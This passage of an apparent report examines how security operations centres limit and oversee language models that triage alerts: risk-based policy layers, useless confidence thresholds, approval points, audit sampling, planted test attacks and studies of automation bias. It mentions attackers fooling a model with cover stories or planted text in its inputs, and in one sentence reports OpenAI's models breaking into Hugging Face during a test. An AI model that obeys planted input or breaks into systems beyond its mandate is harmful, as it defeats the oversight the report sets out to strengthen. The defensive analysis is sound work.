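Checking the risk before calling the model, instead of afterwards, changed no decisions, but it avoided 19% of the calls and let the riskiest alerts reach analysts without the wait of about seven seconds for its answer. The ablation added the risk and confidence conditions together, so it doesn't show which one kept the four attacks from being dismissed.

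### Four lost attacks, and many that never raised an alert

After fixing the configuration, Canale generated three more periods. The detection stage found 128 of 216 attacks, and Gemini 4 lost four of them. These losses are not surprising, because losing none of the earlier 25 attacks is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%.

The result can also change when the alerts stay the same. When Canale rescored an attack that had only one alert, Gemini 4 closed the alert, which it had kept open in the original run. He had set the model's temperature to 0, which is meant to minimise random variation.

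Unfamiliar attacks caused a much larger failure. Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack. In the first three periods, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten types (17%). Gemini 4 had no effect on either number. The detection stage missed the other 67 unfamiliar attacks, so the policy layer had no alerts to protect.

### A confidence threshold that selected nothing

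Canale's Qwen3-4B models always stated a confidence of 0.9, so all their "benign" verdicts passed the policy layer's check. A threshold of 0.91 would have blocked them all. When the stated confidence never varies, no threshold can separate safer closures from riskier ones.

In one of the periods, the confidence check stopped 26 of flash-lite's closures and none of the small models'. The version with one pass of supervised training then missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model. The version with two passes missed none because it closed only 74 of the 482 alerts it received, and it left 10.2 false positives a day.

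A SOC could introduce this fault by replacing one model with another. The same check would still run, but it would no longer restrict anything. A limit that has to hold for any model should therefore use values the model doesn't produce, such as the risk score, the rule that fired, or the machine's entry in the asset inventory. Neither retraining the model nor fooling it with a cover story can change these values.

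Stated confidence can still be useful as an additional condition. If closing an alert requires both low risk and high confidence, the risk limit still applies even when the confidence value is useless. For trained models, Canale suggests that the software also refuse to automatically close any alert whose signals were absent from the training data. That would address unfamiliar attacks directly, but he did not test it.

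### What other limits stop

| Limit | Error it stops | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Output schema | An invented severity level or a missing field | A valid severity level that is wrong |
| Permitted actions | A type of command that the SOC never meant to automate | A permitted command against the wrong target |
| Protected assets | Isolating the payment server | Isolating an unlisted server that payments depend on |
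| Required citations | A verdict based on a log record that doesn't exist | A real record that the model misreads |
| Cap on changes | Hundreds of wrong isolations in an hour | The first few wrong isolations |
| Second model | A mistake that the second model recognises | A mistake that both models make, or one that the second model never sees |

A schema specifies which fields an answer must contain and which values each may take. *LLMs in the SIEM Loop* (Esposito, 2025) tested a similarly narrow format on 70 recordings of attack techniques staged on Windows. Models received a one-sentence summary of each recording and had to return only identifiers from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each recording had one correct identifier. GPT-4o returned exactly that identifier in 3% of cases, and a fine-tuned Mistral-7B did so in 24%.

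The 3% understates GPT-4o's performance, because the model often listed the right identifier along with several wrong ones. But software that acted on the whole list would act on the wrong ones too. Esposito's design includes a validation layer that compares answers with the evidence, but the tested prototype lacked it. A schema can also remove a harmful option; for example, one of Elastic's severity fields has no "low" value.

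**Permitted actions and protected assets.** The simplest way to prevent an action is to give the system no means of taking it. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes a triage system for Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The system reads alerts and recommends responses, but it can't write to the SIEM or isolate a machine. A wrong verdict can still mislead the analyst who reads it. Zane plans to let a later version isolate machines when the model's reported confidence is above a threshold, which would bring back the weakness of relying on that number.

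A SOC that allows containment can list assets that software may not isolate or block without approval. The list has to include every identifier for each asset. If it contains only the payment server's hostname, a command to block the server's IP address would pass the check and have much the same effect as isolating the server. The list can also delay the right response when someone has broken into the payment server, so the software should send a matching proposal to an analyst instead of discarding it. Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases, where confidence is high and there is little potential for harm.

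Software can require a model to cite log records and can easily check that every cited record was in the model's input. In Canale's tests this check would have caught almost nothing, because the models hardly ever cited a record that didn't exist. After Qwen3-4B was trained on all 26 attack types, 99% of the events it cited on real attacks belonged to the attack, but it still closed between 16% and 27% of the attack alerts, depending on the training method.

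A stricter rule could require every "benign" verdict to cite a record that an outsider can't write to, which would block dismissals based only on an attacker's cover story. The model could still satisfy this rule with a true but irrelevant record, such as a schedule showing that an engineer is on call while an intruder is using her account.

**Caps on changes.** Suppose a model mistakes routine traffic for an attack on all 3,000 of a company's machines. If the software caps disconnections at five an hour, only five machines are disconnected before an analyst has to approve the rest. An attacker could exploit the cap by provoking five false disconnections first, so that the response to the real intrusion has to wait for approval.

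Caps do less to prevent wrong dismissals, because closing a single alert can mean missing an attack. On the illustrative day of 1,000 alerts, the model closed about 895, including 3.5 from real attacks. A cap of 900 would have had no effect. A cap of 450 would have kept about half of those real-attack alerts open if the software picked at random which alerts to close, but analysts would have had 445 more alerts to read. A cap on suppression rules should count the machines or alerts each rule affects, because one rule can hide hundreds of alerts.

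### A second model that challenges the verdict

Zane's system uses a second model, called the challenger, to look for unsupported claims and missed evidence. Analysts submitted 60 real alerts from a working SOC in May and June 2026. A fixed filter of known false positives closed nine in about 0.1 seconds each. An investigating model scored the other 51 from 0 to 100. The system treated alerts scoring below 30 as false positives and those above 70 as real attacks, and sent any in between to a person.

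The challenger reviewed 35 of the 51 investigations, changing the score in four and the verdict in none. The reviewed investigations took about five minutes on average, compared with three minutes for the others, although they may also have been harder.

The challenger made some useful corrections. In one case, an administrator had removed 13 accounts from a highly privileged group. The investigating model sent the case to human review, and the challenger agreed but pointed out that the only important evidence missing was the record of where the administrator's session had started. Zane argues that the prospect of review also makes the investigating model more careful, but he didn't run the same alerts without a challenger. Analysts approved 54 of the 60 results. Their ratings are the only measure of correctness, so the study doesn't give a rate of missed attacks.

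The challenger reviews an alert only if the detection rule has a severity level of 14 or 15 (the top of Wazuh's scale), the investigating model's score is between 30 and 70, or the case belongs to a high-impact category such as ransomware. A level 12 alert outside those categories with a score of 20 can therefore be marked a false positive without a second opinion, although a SOC would most want a review when the model is confident and wrong to dismiss an alert.

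The investigating model also follows written instructions to decide whether to call the challenger. It produces the score and chooses the category itself, so only the rule's severity level comes from outside the model. Fixed code could instead send every proposed dismissal to the challenger. In Zane's sample, this would have added at most 11 reviews, because the investigating model classified only 11 alerts as false positives.

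It is uncertain how many real attacks those reviews would keep from being dismissed. In the system Tsegai and colleagues designed, the reviewing roles removed false alarms but never reversed a proposal to dismiss a real attack. A second model also adds little if the same evidence misleads both models.

### Do the limits only move the problem upstream?

One objection is that the policy layer relies on the risk score instead of the model. If the score is too low, the code will apply its rules correctly and still fail to protect against the attack. Canale's results partly support this. In the first three periods, the detection stage missed 82 attacks while Gemini 4 lost none. In the next three, the detection stage missed 88 and Gemini 4 lost four.

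The formula for the score also has a weakness. It divides a rule's score by 31 if the rule fires 300 times a day. When Canale simulated a company that saw 300 new harmless programs a day, detection of attacks by new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. An attacker who could make a rule fire repeatedly might lower its score in the same way, though Canale did not test that. The score also only ranks alerts, so a risk of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack.

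Handling part of the problem before it reaches the model still has advantages. The formula gives the same score each time for the same signals, so a SOC can test every change by replaying old attacks. Engineers can also repair a specific gap. For example, the detection stage used to miss attackers who copied large amounts of data when only one log recorded it. Canale added a baseline for how much data each account normally reads at each hour, and the pipeline then found 29 of 39 such attacks without any extra false positives. He wrote the baseline after seeing the gap, so the result is weak evidence of how well the pipeline would detect the next unfamiliar attack. Changing the model's behaviour was less predictable, as a larger training penalty produced mixed results.

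Analysts never see a detected attack only if all its alerts score below the risk limit and the model closes every one of them. These errors will often occur together, as with the accountant's login, because a quiet attack produces weak signals and also looks harmless to the model. Lowering the risk limit to 0.7 would send her alert to an analyst, but it would send every other alert too, because the pipeline raises alerts only at 0.7 or above. The model would then have nothing to triage.

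## Where can a person review the model's decisions, and what does each arrangement cost?

In the last section's example, the fixed limits allowed the model to close the accountant's alert. A person could have caught the mistake, but only if the SOC had arranged for someone to review the decision. A SOC can add human review at five points, and reviewers at each point miss different errors.

| Arrangement | Errors that reach a person | Delay | When the queue is full |
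|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before any change | Wrong dismissals and wrong actions | Every change waits | Alerts pile up, and attacks continue while containment waits |
| Approval for high-impact changes only | Wrong actions on the SOC's list | Only listed changes wait | The most important responses wait |
| A period in which a person can veto | Any announced change, if someone reads it in time | The length of the period | Every change takes effect unread |
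| Review of doubtful cases | Mistakes that the model or a check flags | Only flagged cases wait | Flagged cases wait, or the SOC flags fewer |
| Later audit of a sample | A small share of all errors, after they take effect | None before the change, but hours or days before a correction | The SOC skips the audit, and nothing visibly breaks |

**Approval before any change** covers the most errors and takes the most time. On the illustrative day of 1,000 alerts, the model wants to close about 895. Reviewing those closures takes 15 hours at one minute each, or about 1,120 hours at 75 minutes each, the length of an average investigation. A one-minute review catches only what an analyst can notice in that time. If the analysts can handle 700 requests a day, the backlog grows by 195 a day, and after ten days a new request waits nearly three days.

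Waiting for a person to approve closing an alert is safe because the alert stays open, but waiting for approval to contain an attacker leaves the attacker connected. In the proof of concept for *AgentSOC*, the model took 480 milliseconds on average to respond, so an analyst who answers after 20 minutes takes 2,500 times as long.

**Approval for high-impact changes** reduces the number of requests, but the SOC has to decide which changes count and enforce the list. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses et al., 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Two models from different providers drafted response plans under rules about which actions needed approval. Putting the rules in the prompt raised one model's compliance and lowered the other's. A fixed program that checked the finished plans removed 466 actions that broke the approval rules, without reducing the share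 of the analysts' own planned tasks that the models' plans included. Approval rules therefore belong in code, so that compliance doesn't depend on how a model responds to the prompt.

With **a veto period**, the software announces a change and carries it out after, say, 15 minutes unless someone objects. This suits closing alerts better than containment, because a SOC loses little by leaving a harmless alert open for another day. The weakness is that changes also go through when nobody has reviewed them, for example when the only analyst on the night shift is busy with another incident. An attacker could try to keep that analyst busy.

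For containment, a SOC can instead take a mild, reversible step first and review it afterwards. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos described to PCQuest how software stops a suspicious process from moving between systems, or a user from opening new sessions, while analysts investigate.

**Review of doubtful cases** works only if something signals the doubt. An analyst would not have received the accountant's alert, because the model stated high confidence. Checking stated confidence is also useless with models like Canale's trained ones, which always state the same value. Separate checks can flag doubtful cases, as Chain-of-Thought Attestation is meant to do, but they miss errors that don't affect the signals they measure. Bugal says that Sophos closes more than half of its managed cases autonomously and passes a case on for further analysis when an earlier stage's confidence is too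 low. He gives no rate of wrong closures.

### Nobody approves an alert that has disappeared

Approval protects against wrong actions because the model has to ask a person before it acts. It doesn't protect against wrong dismissals unless the SOC also requires approval for closing alerts. The second arrangement usually doesn't require this, because closing a single alert looks minor.

Canale's automatic policy, scaled to the illustrative day, would propose about 63 containment actions, 60 of them against harmless activity. Suppose an analyst reviews all 63 and never makes a mistake. She rejects the 60 wrong ones and approves the other three, so the SOC avoids every misdirected response. But she never sees the 3.5 attacks that the model dismissed, so the SOC still loses a third of the attacks it detects, even though a person approves every containment action.

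Suppression rules should count as high-impact changes for the same reason. Once a reviewer approves a rule, no one gets another chance to question the dismissals it causes.

### What official guidance says about approval

Official guidance is mostly about actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers AI agents in general. Its co-authors include CISA and the NSA in the United States and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It advises that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An agent should get approval before taking any high-impact action. Its examples of steps that need a checkpoint are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A person should review requests to delete logs before they are carried out, and an agent in an uncertain situation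 should stop and pass the matter to a person.

The guidance also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Isolating a payment server is unlikely to qualify, even with human approval.

In its 27 May advice on AI in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Closing an alert changes its state, so a strict reader would require approval for all 895 closures, but another reader would automate them because each is narrow and easy to reverse. The agency's example of a SOC leans towards automation. The organisation gradually becomes confident that its platform can suppress false positives, and the example doesn't mention anyone checking the suppressed alerts.

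In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations need clear approval points for higher-risk activities. It added that people must be able to review AI-driven actions and reverse them where necessary.

In a discussion paper for a working session in May, the US standards agency NIST (2026) was still considering whether its draft Cyber AI Profile should have a separate section on agents, which would cover the difficulty of human oversight among other topics. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the draft emphasises human oversight of actions that AI carries out or influences.

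The joint guidance recommends audits that combine human review with automated analysis of logs. It doesn't specify how many decisions to audit, though that number largely determines whether an audit of dismissed alerts can find mistakes.

### How many dismissed alerts must a SOC re-read?

The dismissed pile on the illustrative day has 895 alerts, about 3.5 of them from attacks, so the attack rate r is 0.39%. The chance that a random sample of n alerts contains at least one attack is approximately

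1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

An audit of 50 alerts would have a 1 − 0.9961⁵⁰, or about 18%, chance of finding at least one attack. If repeated daily, it would find an attack about once every five days. At 75 minutes per alert, it would occupy nearly eight analysts.

If an audit of 50 decisions finds no errors, the SOC can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 6%, by the same 3/n calculation as for the nightly backups. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews without an error, which is 60 days of auditing at 50 a day and 3,750 hours of work. If the SOC changes the model or the prompt during those 60 days, it has to restart the count.

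Even a 0.1% attack rate among dismissed alerts may be the wrong target. On the illustrative day, it would allow about 0.9 dismissed attacks, or 9% of those the SOC had detected. Where attacks are rarer, a model could meet the target while dismissing every attack. At the 0.01% attack rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day has one attack every ten days. If the model dismissed all of these attacks, they would make up about 0.011% of dismissed alerts, and the SOC could complete its 3,000 reviews and correctly report a rate below 0.1%.

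Random sampling is a very inefficient way to estimate the most important figure, the loss rate, which is the share of attacks that the model dismisses. With the illustrative day's model and the 0.01% attack rate, about one dismissed alert in 26,000 would be a real attack. An auditor who reviewed 50 dismissed alerts a day would take about 17 months on average to find the first one, assuming they recognised every attack they saw.

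### Choosing the sample and planting attacks

An audit finds more attacks if it concentrates on the alerts most likely to be real. If a risk score placed two of the 3.5 dismissed attacks among the 100 riskiest alerts, reviewing a random 50 of those 100 would find one attack on average, compared with 0.2 for a random 50 from all the dismissed alerts.

The same selection distorts the estimate, because the auditor would see an attack rate of 2%, five times the true rate for the pile. The SOC can correct this by sampling both groups and weighting each attack it finds. If it reviews 40 of the 100 riskiest alerts and 10 of the other 795, each attack found in the first group counts as 2.5 attacks and each one in the second as 79.5. The corrected estimate is right on average but very noisy, because a single attack found in the second group would add about 80 dismissed attacks to that day's estimate.

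Risk-weighted sampling can also miss attacks that receive low risk scores. The accountant's alert scored too low for an audit of the riskiest dismissals to select it. *PACT*, a method for choosing which alerts analysts should label, combines alerts near a classifier's decision threshold with those that have high scores. Neither group would include an attack that the classifier scored as clearly harmless. A SOC that weights its audit by risk should therefore also review some dismissals at random, even though most of these reviews will find nothing.

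Planted test attacks measure the loss rate more directly. The SOC stages attacks on its own systems, keeps a private list of them and counts how many still have an open alert after triage. If the model dismisses 35 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its loss rate is about 26% to 45%. Finding 35 dismissed attacks by random audit would take about 9,000 reviews, even on the illustrative day. The test also covers detection, because some planted attacks may raise no alert.

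The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Security teams stage attacks they know, often with public tools whose traces already match the detection rules. Canale's detection stage did far worse on unfamiliar attacks, so a set of familiar tests could miss most of the problem. Staged attacks can also be identifiable as tests, for example if they all come from one test account. A model that is given past cases may then learn to treat that account as suspicious, which would raise its score without making it better at catching real intruders.

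Each of these checks covers part of what the others miss. Planted attacks give a usable estimate of how often the model dismisses known attack methods. Reviewing the risk-weighted sample finds real dismissed attacks with a tolerable amount of work, and reviewing a small random sample has some chance of revealing a type of attack that nobody thought to plant.

### Can software learn which alerts to pass on?

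In learning to defer, one model makes a decision and a second model either accepts it or sends the case to a person. This is a more elaborate way of having people review doubtful cases, because the second model learns from earlier cases which decisions need review.

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built a version that uses no language model and keeps learning from analysts' corrections. Four conventional classifiers together label each alert critical, high, medium, low or normal. If an analyst has already checked a matching alert, the software reuses that analyst's label. For each remaining alert, a reinforcement learning agent either accepts the classifiers' label or defers to an analyst.

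The agent's score for each choice depends on what the analyst finds:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Deferred, label wrong, alert really critical | +9 |
| Deferred, label wrong, alert really high | +7 |
| Deferred, label wrong, alert really medium | +5 |
| Deferred, label wrong, alert really low | +3 |
| Deferred, label wrong, alert really normal | +1 |
| Deferred, label right | −5 |
| Not deferred | 0 |

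As with Canale's training reward, these numbers imply an unstated threshold for deferring an alert. Suppose an alert labelled normal has probability e of being critical and is otherwise harmless. Deferring it has an expected score of 9e − 5(1 − e), which is positive only when e is above 5/14, or about 36%. Accepting the label carries no penalty, so, leaving aside rewards from later alerts, the best policy would accept "normal" for an alert with a one-in-three chance of being a critical attack. Jalalvand and colleagues say that a SOC can change the values and that they did not tune them.

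The simulation used two public collections of network traffic and covered 12 weeks of round-the-clock work, with about 400 alerts an hour. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from one minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The datasets' labels were used as the analyst's decisions, so the simulated analyst never made a mistake.

| Accuracy on critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
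|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixed rule: defer unless three of four classifiers agree | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Learning agent | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share of critical alerts the agent reached | 99.7% | 63% |

On UNSW-NB15, the agent also deferred to a person less often over time, from 16 times an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. On CICIDS2017, the rate stayed at 13 an hour.

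The 100% figure is misleading because it covers only the alerts that the agent reached before the analyst's time ran out. On CICIDS2017, the agent left about 363 of the 400 alerts each hour unexamined, and these kept the classifiers' labels. It never reached 205 of the 553 critical alerts.

Those 205 critical alerts were probably not a fair sample. The software sorted each hour's alerts by the classifiers' label, most severe first, so a critical alert wrongly labelled normal went to the bottom of the list. The totals suggest that the agent rarely got that far. The classifiers had correctly labelled about 345 critical alerts, and the agent reached 348. They had wrongly labelled about 20,800 normal alerts as threats, and the agent reached 20,853 normal alerts. Both figures fit with the agent having mostly reviewed alerts already labelled as threats. In that case, accuracy across all 553 critical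 alerts could be as low as 63%, hardly better than the classifiers alone. If the 205 were a fair sample, it would be about 86%.

The other collection doesn't help answer the question, because its classifiers never labelled an attack normal. The study is therefore good evidence that a learning agent can improve the ranking of alerts already recognised as threats, but very weak evidence that it can recover dismissed attacks. A SOC using this method could reserve part of each hour for reviewing alerts at the bottom of the list.

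Reusing analysts' labels creates another risk. If a tired analyst wrongly marks an alert normal, the software stores that label and applies it to every later match, so one mistake works like a suppression rule. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest having several analysts check a label before the software stores it, or having experts audit the stored labels.

### What should the reviewer see?

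If an analyst sees only "Close: address belongs to a commercial VPN, confidence 0.94", she can agree or disagree with the model, but she can't check it. A more useful request for the accountant's alert would look like this:

```
CHANGE       Close alert A-20417 (now open, medium severity)
RAW RECORD   02:14 successful login; first use of this address
CLAIM        "Address belongs to a commercial VPN"
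SOURCE       Blog post, unknown author, 31 days old; no second source
NOT CHECKED  What the account did after 02:14
TO UNDO      Reopen the alert; logs remain searchable for 90 days
```

The raw record lets the reviewer form a view without relying on the model's summary, where Pandey and Bhujang's planted text had its largest effect. The request should also mark the fields an outsider can write, such as the browser name. The source line shows that the case for closing the alert rests on one unknown blog. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommends that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. Fixed software should fill in these lines from its own retrieval records, because models are poor at naming the document that influenced them.

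The line in a review request that describes the change has to come from the command the software will run, because the target in the model's explanation can be different. A request for a suppression rule should also include the number of machines and recent alerts the rule matches.

How far a decision can be undone affects how much care it needs. Reopening a dismissed alert takes one command, but an intruder may have had hours to act in the meantime, and once the logs expire there may be nothing left to investigate.

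### Extending autonomy and taking it back

A SOC can begin by having the model record verdicts that have no effect, while analysts decide without seeing them. Later, the model proposes changes and analysts approve them. The model then acts alone on one narrow class of alert, such as failed logins from company laptops, with audits of the alerts it closed. If the results remain good, the SOC adds another class. The model needs separate permission to close alerts and to contain threats, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

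The number of attacks tested is a better basis for each step than elapsed time. A trial on 1,000 alerts might include only ten attacks, and a model that dismisses none of them could still have a loss rate of up to about 26%. Ruling out a loss rate above 5% takes about 60 attacks with none dismissed, and the SOC would have to plant most of them.

Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing autonomous decisions. If a SOC used the illustrative model on 1,000 alerts a day and 0.01% of them were attacks, the model would dismiss more than 80,000 alerts in the first 90 days, including about three attacks. Reviewers could easily miss all three and conclude that the trial had gone well.

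The joint guidance recommends increasing autonomy in phases, rolling it back after failures, and restricting an agent's permissions automatically when its behaviour is unexpected. For triage, the triggers could include these:

| Event | What the software withdraws |
|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or source of threat intelligence | All automatic closing, until the planted attacks have run again |
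| A dismissed attack, planted or real | Closing of that class of alert, with a second look at similar closures |
| A sudden change in the share of alerts closed or in stated confidence | All automatic closing, until someone explains the change |
| Containment of the wrong target | That action for that class of target |
| Audits that fall behind schedule | Closures beyond the number the SOC can still audit |

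The first trigger matters even when the new model is better on average, because changing models can greatly alter a system's miss rate, as Tsegai and colleagues found. The last trigger addresses the main weakness of audits, which is that skipping them has no immediate consequence.

On the illustrative day, withdrawing the model's autonomy returns 895 alerts to analysts who had been reading 105. If the SOC has cut staff in the meantime, most of those alerts will stay unread, and it may miss more attacks with the model off than with it on. The SOC therefore needs to plan in advance how to rank alerts without the model, such as by the detection stage's risk score, and keep enough analysts to work through the top of the list.

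## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong. One reason people fail to notice is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias leads people either to accept a machine's wrong answer without enough checking or to not look for a problem because the machine didn't flag one.

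An analyst who reads and approves the request to close the accountant's alert may be making the first mistake. She makes the second if the software closes the alert by itself and she never looks through the closed alerts. She can also make it in an alert she has opened, if the model's summary leaves out an important record and she doesn't search the logs for it.

### A trial with 167 security analysts

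*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how analysts respond to correct and incorrect advice. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside the company each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious.

Fifty-six analysts saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written reason for it. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

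The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email shown as if the agent had labeled it harmless and one harmless email shown as if the agent had labeled it malicious. The false labels came with plausible reasons. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 was shown with a reason that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

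| Email and the agent's verdict | Error rate with the agent | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly labelled | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrongly labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly labelled | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack, an increase of 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 46). Correct "harmless" verdicts cut false alarms from 35% to 14%.

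Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the difference in the last row is not statistically significant. The evidence is weak, since with only one such email per analyst, the data are consistent with anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 24-point rise.

The agent's effect on missed attacks depends on how often it is wrong. If it correctly labels a share s of the malicious emails, analysts who review all its verdicts miss

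12% × s + 46% × (1 − s)

Analysts advised by the agent would miss 18% of attacks, the same share as without it, if the agent recognised about 82% of attacks. Bono writes that Microsoft's internal measurements put the agent close to 80%, so its advice would leave the number of missed attacks about the same while preventing many false alarms. If analysts treated alerts as they treated these emails, those advised by a model that recognised only 65% of attacks would miss about 24% of them.

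### Bias or reasonable trust?

Some of the extra misses may not be automation bias. Bono told the analysts, correctly for their queues, that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time. He also awarded four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so answering "malicious" earned more points on average only when the chance that the email was malicious was above 20%. An analyst who started from a 5% chance needed evidence almost five times as likely to come from a malicious email as from a harmless one to justify answering "malicious". An analyst could therefore agree with the agent more often than the control group did and still be reasoning well.

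The order of the emails may also have affected the result. Analysts with the agent always saw the wrongly dismissed attack after the five emails the agent had flagged, while the control group saw its emails in random order. Another group saw the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts. Comparing that group with the others could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the published table of errors leaves it out.

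Nor does the trial isolate the effect of explanations, because the analysts who had access to the agent's reasons also saw its verdicts.

### Is it worth reviewing what the model dismissed?

Analysts who reviewed the emails that an agent had called harmless caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly dismissed. With an agent that recognises 80% of malicious emails, analysts find about 81% of all attacks if they review everything, compared with about 70% if they see only the flagged emails. Even so, Bono recommends closing the emails that the agent calls harmless without review, because analysts tend to agree with it anyway.

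To find those extra attacks, analysts with the agent spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The published table gives the unit as seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes.) Reviewing the 20 dismissed emails in a queue therefore took about 36 minutes and recovered an attack roughly half the time. On the illustrative day, where one dismissed alert in 256 is an attack, analysts working with the same speed and accuracy would need about 14 hours to recover each attack. At $60 an hour, this would cost about $850, far less than the $100,000 assumed earlier for a missed attack.

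Reviewers in a real SOC would probably do worse than this, because alerts usually take longer to check than emails, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of correct dismissals in a row may stop reading closely.

### Evidence from other work

Experiments in other fields also find automation bias, but its size varies too much to apply their numbers to security analysts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so 7% is not the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the wrong reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

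The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. For a SOC, this suggests making it as easy to reject a proposed closure as to approve it.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some evidence that professionals are less prone to automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the result. However, Bono's participants were also professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay, and wrong "harmless" verdicts still had a large effect on them.

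### What practitioners fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for a study published in August 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who stage attacks to test defences. All had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

The practitioners accepted models for writing reports, summarising threat intelligence, explaining unfamiliar logs and training new staff. Most rejected them for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. In almost all the interviews, practitioners rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above invented facts and data leaks, mainly because it could lead them to miss attacks. One security chief said their worries had shifted from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

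A SOC manager said that analysts might start to trust a model once they find that it works, then skip one check because that is easier, and then another. Others blamed tiredness, inexperience, persuasive wording and a weaker sense of responsibility when a model is involved in the decision. These are mostly predictions, but a few practitioners admitted that they don't always verify a model's output.

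They disagreed about several remedies:

- **Explanations.** Many wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could check its answers. One engineer warned that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and an analyst said its citations are not always reliable.
- **Experience.** Some valued models most as help for junior staff, while others thought only experts could reliably spot the errors. Bono's data complicate the second view, because analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others did. He suggests that juniors simply handle more reported emails in their daily work.
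- **Automation.** Security chiefs considered it unavoidable given the volume of alerts, and one had already deployed a model to triage logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them. Most analysts preferred a model that only assists.

A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would keep more attacks in the queue, but people also make mistakes. In Bono's trial, analysts accepted 54% of the false "malicious" verdicts.

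### What analysts do with models

Records of daily use suggest that many analysts keep models away from the final decision. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the ten months of GPT-4 queries mentioned earlier, found that analysts mainly used the model to make sense of technical material and gather context. The queries don't show whether the analysts checked the answers.

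Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, found a similar pattern in 892 Reddit posts by practitioners, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posts discussed incident response and triage more than any other use, but those about tools already in use focused on lower-risk tasks whose results are easier to check. The researchers could not verify that the writers had the jobs they claimed.

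*Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues) describes how two doctoral students spent about six months in 2025 working inside a multinational company's SOC. They handled alerts for a month, then worked with the analysts to build tools that explained incidents, wrote database queries and found machines missing from the monitoring system.

The analysts noticed some of the model's mistakes. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same fieldwork, reports that early versions of the query tool filled in generic or invented values. The analysts complained, and the researchers added a box for pasting in the relevant logs. Unlike a wrongly closed alert, a bad query tends to be noticed when someone runs it, so success with the query tool is little evidence of how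 well analysts would review dismissals.

A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. One said they used the tools when they needed them, which Hahn and colleagues took as a sign that the team had not become dependent. This conclusion is an impression from a brief follow-up, as the study did not measure error rates. Hahn and colleagues leave the effect of long-term reliance on analysts' skill and judgement to future work.

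A reviewer who reads only a model's summary may miss evidence needed to judge the alert. In the fieldwork, to close an alert, the students often had to combine records from several systems or ask the affected employee what had happened. In the accountant's case, the SOC could settle the matter by asking her whether she had logged in at 02:14, provided it used a channel the intruder doesn't control.

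### Would competing explanations help?

Some designers argue that analysts would review more carefully if they saw evidence for and against several explanations instead of one verdict with a score. The reasoning is that a fact can seem to support a verdict even when it fits the alternative just as well. Here are two facts about the accountant's login, with invented probabilities:

| Fact | Chance if she is travelling | Chance if someone stole her password |
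|---|---|---|
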